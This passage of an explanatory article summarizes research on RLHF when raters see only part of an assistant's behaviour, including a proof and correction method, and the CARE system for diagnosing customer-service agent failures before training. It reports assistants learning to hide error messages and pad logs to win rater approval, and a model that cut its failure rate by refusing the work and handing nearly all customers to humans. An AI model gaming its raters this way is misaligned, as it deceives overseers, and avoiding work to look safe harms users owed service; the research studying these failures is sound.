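The opposite failure, *overjustification*, occurs when the assistant sacrifices value to stop the rater from underestimating its work. In one example, a successful installation normally leaves an empty log, but a sceptical rater who sees one suspects that the assistant did nothing. The assistant therefore learns to produce a long log, which the rater dislikes but finds reassuring. The researchers compare this to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting explaining past work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

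They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if each course of events always produces the same observation and RLHF favours behaviour that is not truly the best over behaviour that is. Real raters don't know exactly how the assistant behaves and how its environment works. If an ideally rational rater did, the problem would disappear, because the rater could calculate the assistant's average performance without seeing anything.

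If developers knew what raters could see and what they believed about the rest, they could correct for some of the distortion. With full observation and unlimited comparisons, feedback determines the value of every course of events up to an added constant. With partial observation, a value function $\tilde G$ fits the same feedback if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma,$$

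where $c$ is a constant. The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ holds the rater's beliefs, and its kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains the changes in value that leave every observation's expected value the same. The set $\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ contains the value functions that can arise from adding up rewards step by step. Feedback cannot reveal any $G'$ that belongs to both sets.

In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so feedback reveals only the average value of the two cases, weighted by the rater's beliefs. A learned reward could put far too much value on success with the messages off, and the assistant would still have a reason to hide errors. In the example with the long log, no such ambiguity remains, so a correct model of the rater's beliefs is enough to recover the true values.

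Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of them, and the corrected version found it in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. They also knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly. When there is no ambiguity, small errors about those beliefs lead to only small errors in the learned values, but nobody has a complete model of what a real rater believes about a complex system. Developers could instead pay for some ratings based on full records, or let raters question the assistant about what they didn't see.

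### Assigning a cause before training

A developer with full records can try to find out why a run failed before training on it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for a food-delivery company's customer-service agent. A separate, more capable model inspects the agent's conversations and has another reviewer check each suspected failure. Cases that depend heavily on evidence missing from the log cannot qualify as high-confidence candidates, and inconclusive cases never become training examples.

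CARE then assigns each confirmed failure a cause:

| Cause | What follows |
|---|---|
| The model made a bad decision with working tools and the same context | The case can be used for training |
| The instructions or company policy were wrong or unclear | Staff revise them |
| A tool or the surrounding software failed | Engineers repair it |
| The inspection's verdict was unsupported | The system discards the verdict and adjusts the evaluator |
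| A timeout or missing file interrupted the work | Staff restore the service, without judging the model |

Where possible, the system replays the case and changes the model, instructions or tools one at a time. If it cannot isolate one cause, it records several or marks the cause as unknown. This prevents the model from learning, for instance, to work around a broken tool. The categories only partly match the distinction between evidence gaps and inference errors. A tool that returns nothing leaves the model without evidence and needs repair, but if the model skips a tool, CARE can treat that as a bad decision.

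For each failure it attributes to the model, CARE finds the first wrong decision and writes a small correction using only what the model could have known at that point. In one example, the tool reported only that an order had not been picked up, and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The correction may remove that claim but may not add the order's true status if it became known only later. Otherwise, training would reward the model for asserting facts it did not have, much as rewarding only outcomes encourages lucky guesses.

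The model in training produces a new response at the point of the mistake rather than copying the correction. A frozen copy of the same model provides the target for each word, using the diagnosis and the correction, which the model in training never receives.

Over five rounds, confirmed failures fell from 6.42% to 1.97% of 559 simulated conversations, or from about 36 to 11. GPT-5.4, which the company had been using, had a failure rate of 4.60%. The new model completed 94.1% of the simulated cases correctly, still below GPT-5.4's 96.8%. User satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it, though the final difference was not statistically significant.

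A low failure rate is not enough, because a model can achieve one by not doing the work. In one comparison, another version was trained on the same corrections to prefer the corrected response to the original. Its rate of confirmed failures was even lower, at 1.88%, but it completed only 15.1% of the cases because it immediately handed customers over to human staff. The puzzle model that abstained on everything avoided mistakes in the same way.

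It is unknown how much diagnosing causes contributed to the results. Jiang and colleagues do not report how often CARE assigned the right cause, and their comparisons all used the same set of attributed failures. Engineers also fixed the software around the model between rounds. To measure the effect of attribution, the researchers would need to train a second model on every confirmed failure, whatever its cause.
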